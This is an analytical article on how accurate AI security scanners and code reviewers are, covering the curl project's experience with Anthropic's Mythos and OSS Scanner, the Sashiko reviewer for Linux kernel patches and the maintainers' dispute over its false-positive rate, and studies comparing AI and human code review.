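In May 2026, the curl project received the results of a scan by Mythos, an Anthropic model that the company had at first released only to selected organisations because of its ability to find security flaws. The scan listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". After several hours of checking, curl's security team concluded that one was a low-severity vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug, and three were false positives because curl's documentation already described the behaviour.

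According to its methodology note, the scan rechecked every finding against the source code before recording it. Rereading the source can show what the code does, but not whether the project has knowingly accepted that behavior. The scan also listed about twenty ordinary bugs, and Stenberg found barely any false positives among them. The model was much better at finding bugs than at judging which of them were vulnerabilities.

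A larger scan supports this. On 5 November, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that checks important open-source projects, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities.

| Maintainers' verdict | Mythos scan, May 2026 | OSS Scanner, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 1 | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 1 | 36 |
| Neither | 3 | 4 |
| **Total claimed as vulnerabilities** | **5** | **45** |

The November scan had a precision of 11% if only vulnerabilities count, and 91% if any real fault counts. One of the four remaining findings had the problem backwards, and its suggested patch would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. The table doesn't show whether the scanners improved, because five findings are too few and curl had meanwhile become stricter about what it calls a vulnerability.

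Before the Mythos scan, other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl in less than a year. As real flaws become rarer, the share of a scanner's findings that are correct tends to fall even if the scanner is no worse, as also happens with filters on review comments. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mostly marketing, but such heavily checked code is a hard test for any tool.

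In September, the same OSS Scanner had found one of curl's worst flaws in a long time. Under rare conditions, a malicious server could run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file to it. Luna Tong of Anthropic reported the flaw with a working reproduction, and the security team confirmed it within hours. The scanner usually overrates severity, but a project that ignored it for that reason would have missed this flaw.

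### Sashiko, the kernel's AI reviewer

Kernel developers propose changes by sending patches to mailing lists, where other developers review them. Roman Gushchin (2026) announced an AI reviewer for these patches on 17 March in *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)*. He had built it with colleagues at Google, and it used Gemini 3.1 Pro to review every patch sent to the main kernel list and several others. The reviewer, Sashiko, works in stages that make the model look at a patch from different angles. Its instructions build on prompts by another developer, Chris Mason, add notes for particular parts of the kernel, and tell the model to read the surrounding code as well as the diff.

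Gushchin tested Sashiko on 1,000 recent bugs. When kernel developers fix a bug, they often add a "Fixes:" tag that names the earlier change that introduced it, which makes it possible to test whether a reviewer would have caught the bug in that change. Sashiko found 53% of the bugs, up from a little over 30% a couple of months earlier. Human reviewers had missed all 1,000, but the sample excludes every bug they caught before it entered the kernel, so the result doesn't show that Sashiko is better than they are.

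The 53% figure measures recall. Every change in the set was faulty, so it can't be used to measure how often Sashiko raises false alarms. Gushchin said false positives were much harder to measure. Manual checks suggested that Sashiko was rarely "dead wrong" but sometimes nitpicked or reported too many unimportant issues. Gushchin asked for a set of patches that experts had checked and found correct, which would make it possible to measure false positives.

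### Sixty per cent of what?

Within days, kernel maintainers were disagreeing about false positives. LWN's *The role of LLMs in patch review* reports that Andrew Morton, who maintains the kernel's memory-management code, proposed requiring developers to respond to Sashiko's feedback on their patches. Lorenzo Stoakes, who maintains part of the same code, objected. In a reply to Sashiko's announcement (2026), Stoakes had welcomed the tool but thought it would be premature for memory management until the false positive rate came down "a fair bit".

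Morton pointed to a hit rate of about 60% on actual bugs. According to *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026), an analysis by a Microsoft employee, Stoakes answered that this was the rate per review, not per comment. A review with one real bug and four false alarms counts as a success under Morton's measure, but the patch's author has to deal with all five comments.

The analysis covered 466 findings from 204 memory-management reviews, or about 2.3 per review. If the reviews Morton had in mind had the same average, and a hit means at least one real bug, then 100 reviews would contain about 228 findings and 60 of the reviews would be hits. If each hit had only one real finding, 60 of the 228 findings (26%) would be real. If each of the other 40 reviews had one false finding and all other findings were real, 188 (82%) would be real. Morton's figure is therefore consistent with most findings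 being false or most being real.

The same analysis sorted the findings by topic, using a program that searched for typical phrases. It didn't check whether the findings were correct.

| Subject of the finding | Share |
|---|---|
| The submitted patch | 72% |
| How the patch interacts with existing code | 12% |
| A problem that was there before the patch | 9% |
| Unclassified | 8% |

About four in five reviews mentioned no older problems, but in the others these problems took up 28% of the text on average, so some authors had to read a good deal about bugs they hadn't written. A judge that accepts only what the diff supports, like HalluJudge, might reject many of the findings about older problems and many of those about interactions, although some of them describe real faults.

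The analysis also looked for findings that recurred across reviews in 16 parts of the kernel, and found only one pair with similar text. This is some evidence that Sashiko doesn't attach the same generic comments to every patch, but comparing text would miss the same advice worded differently.

Developers continued to disagree. In the thread *Stop false review statements*, one called Sashiko's output "useless noise", while another had seen it find many real bugs, some in patches that people had already approved. The developers of the ext4 file system tested it by sending its reviews only to the patch's author and the maintainer. They were satisfied with the false positive rate and decided to have the reviews sent to their public list, according to *Re: Stop false review statements* (2026). *Linus Torvalds rebukes anti-AI stances in the Linux kernel code review process* (Ferreira, 2026) reported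 in July that Torvalds, who leads the kernel project, had defended AI as "clearly a useful" tool in a quarrel over Sashiko. Both sides may be describing their own experience accurately, because Sashiko's notes cover some parts of the kernel better than others.

### Why the reports got better

Newer models are an obvious explanation. In April, Stenberg polled other open-source developers, and people from more than twenty projects, including Firefox, git and Python, said they had seen the same trend. Most of these projects presumably hadn't changed their reporting rules in the same month as curl, which suggests a common cause. But Stenberg called the poll unscientific, and the common cause could also be new tools and prompts, which spread at the same time as new models. Gushchin credited Sashiko's improvement to both better models and better instructions, without separating their effects.

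Tools that run code may account for some of the change. Many reports now include a script that triggers the flaw, and Stenberg says producing one takes only "a prompt or two". If a model runs the script and nothing happens, it can drop the claim. But a script isn't evidence of a flaw until someone has run it, as the HTTP/3 report with its fake debugger session showed.

The role of money in the invented reports is unclear. They disappeared soon after the bounty ended, perhaps because people who had sent unchecked output in the hope of a reward stopped. But Stenberg's early data, which covered only the first few days, showed little effect. Brockmeier also quotes a member of Stenberg's audience whose project had never offered a bounty but had seen a 600% increase in such reports.

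People may also be checking more before they submit. Rogers's list arrived in the same year as the HTTP/3 report, so AI tools of that time could already produce useful findings for someone who knew how to use them. Reporters seldom say which model they used, and maintainers can't tell how many findings a person or a second model discarded before the report was submitted. The models may invent less than they did in 2025, or their inventions may no longer reach curl.

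For the same reason, curl's figures can't be compared with those of Liu and colleagues, who found that nearly 50% of unfiltered comments from small models were invented. A fair test would run models from 2025 and 2026 on the same version of curl, with and without the ability to execute code, and have the maintainers judge all the output. Testing the effect of money would require comparing projects that kept their bounties with projects that ended them.

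### Human and AI reviewers across many projects

Larger studies have compared human and AI reviewers, but with older data or narrower tasks. The conversations that Zhong and colleagues analysed end in November 2025, before curl's reversal. In those conversations, AI tools suggested replacement code 88,011 times and people did so 25,673 times. Developers adopted a much smaller share of the AI suggestions, so the number adopted was almost the same for both groups, about 14,600 from AI tools and 14,500 from people. They passed over roughly 73,000 AI suggestions and 11,000 human ones.

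More than half of the rejected AI suggestions were either incorrect or concerned a problem that the developer fixed in another way. In the second case the comment may still have been useful, so the adoption rate may understate what the tools contributed. However, the AI suggestions that developers adopted made the code larger and more complex than human suggestions did.

AI comments were also far longer, at 29.6 tokens per line of human-written code under review, compared with 4.1 for human comments. The researchers read 100 comments by hand and found that AI and human reviewers identified similar problems and proposed similar fixes, but the AI tools added titles, severity labels, output from other tools and lists of further files to update. This extra material resembles what Stenberg complained about in security reports, and it is probably the easiest remaining fault to fix.

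Human reviewers asked about purpose or design in about 31% of their comments on human-written code, while the AI tools hardly ever did. A reviewer that never asks why a change exists can still find bugs in it, but is unlikely to notice that the change is unnecessary.

*AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* found a similar gap in November 2026, in reviews of instruction files for AI agents. The researchers collected 1,962 verified concerns from 468 pull requests and ran three AI reviewers on nearly all of the pull requests. The AI reviewers raised only 1.3% to 3.9% of these concerns. Completeness and factual correctness made up about a quarter of what people raised, but only 5% of what the AI reviewers raised. The AI reviewers commented far more on surface structure and almost never noticed content that was unnecessary, out of date or invented.

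The low scores don't apply directly to code, because an instruction file is prose that no compiler or test can check. Some concerns were also harder to find because the tools had the whole repository but no web access. Unlike the people who verified the concerns, the tools couldn't look up whether a software version existed or a recommendation had expired.

curl's own pull requests give a more favourable picture of AI review. Stenberg still considers human reviews much better, particularly at keeping a change consistent with the project's design. But on complicated changes, the AI reviewers often find another problem or two after the humans have run out of objections, and more often than not it is worth fixing before the merge.
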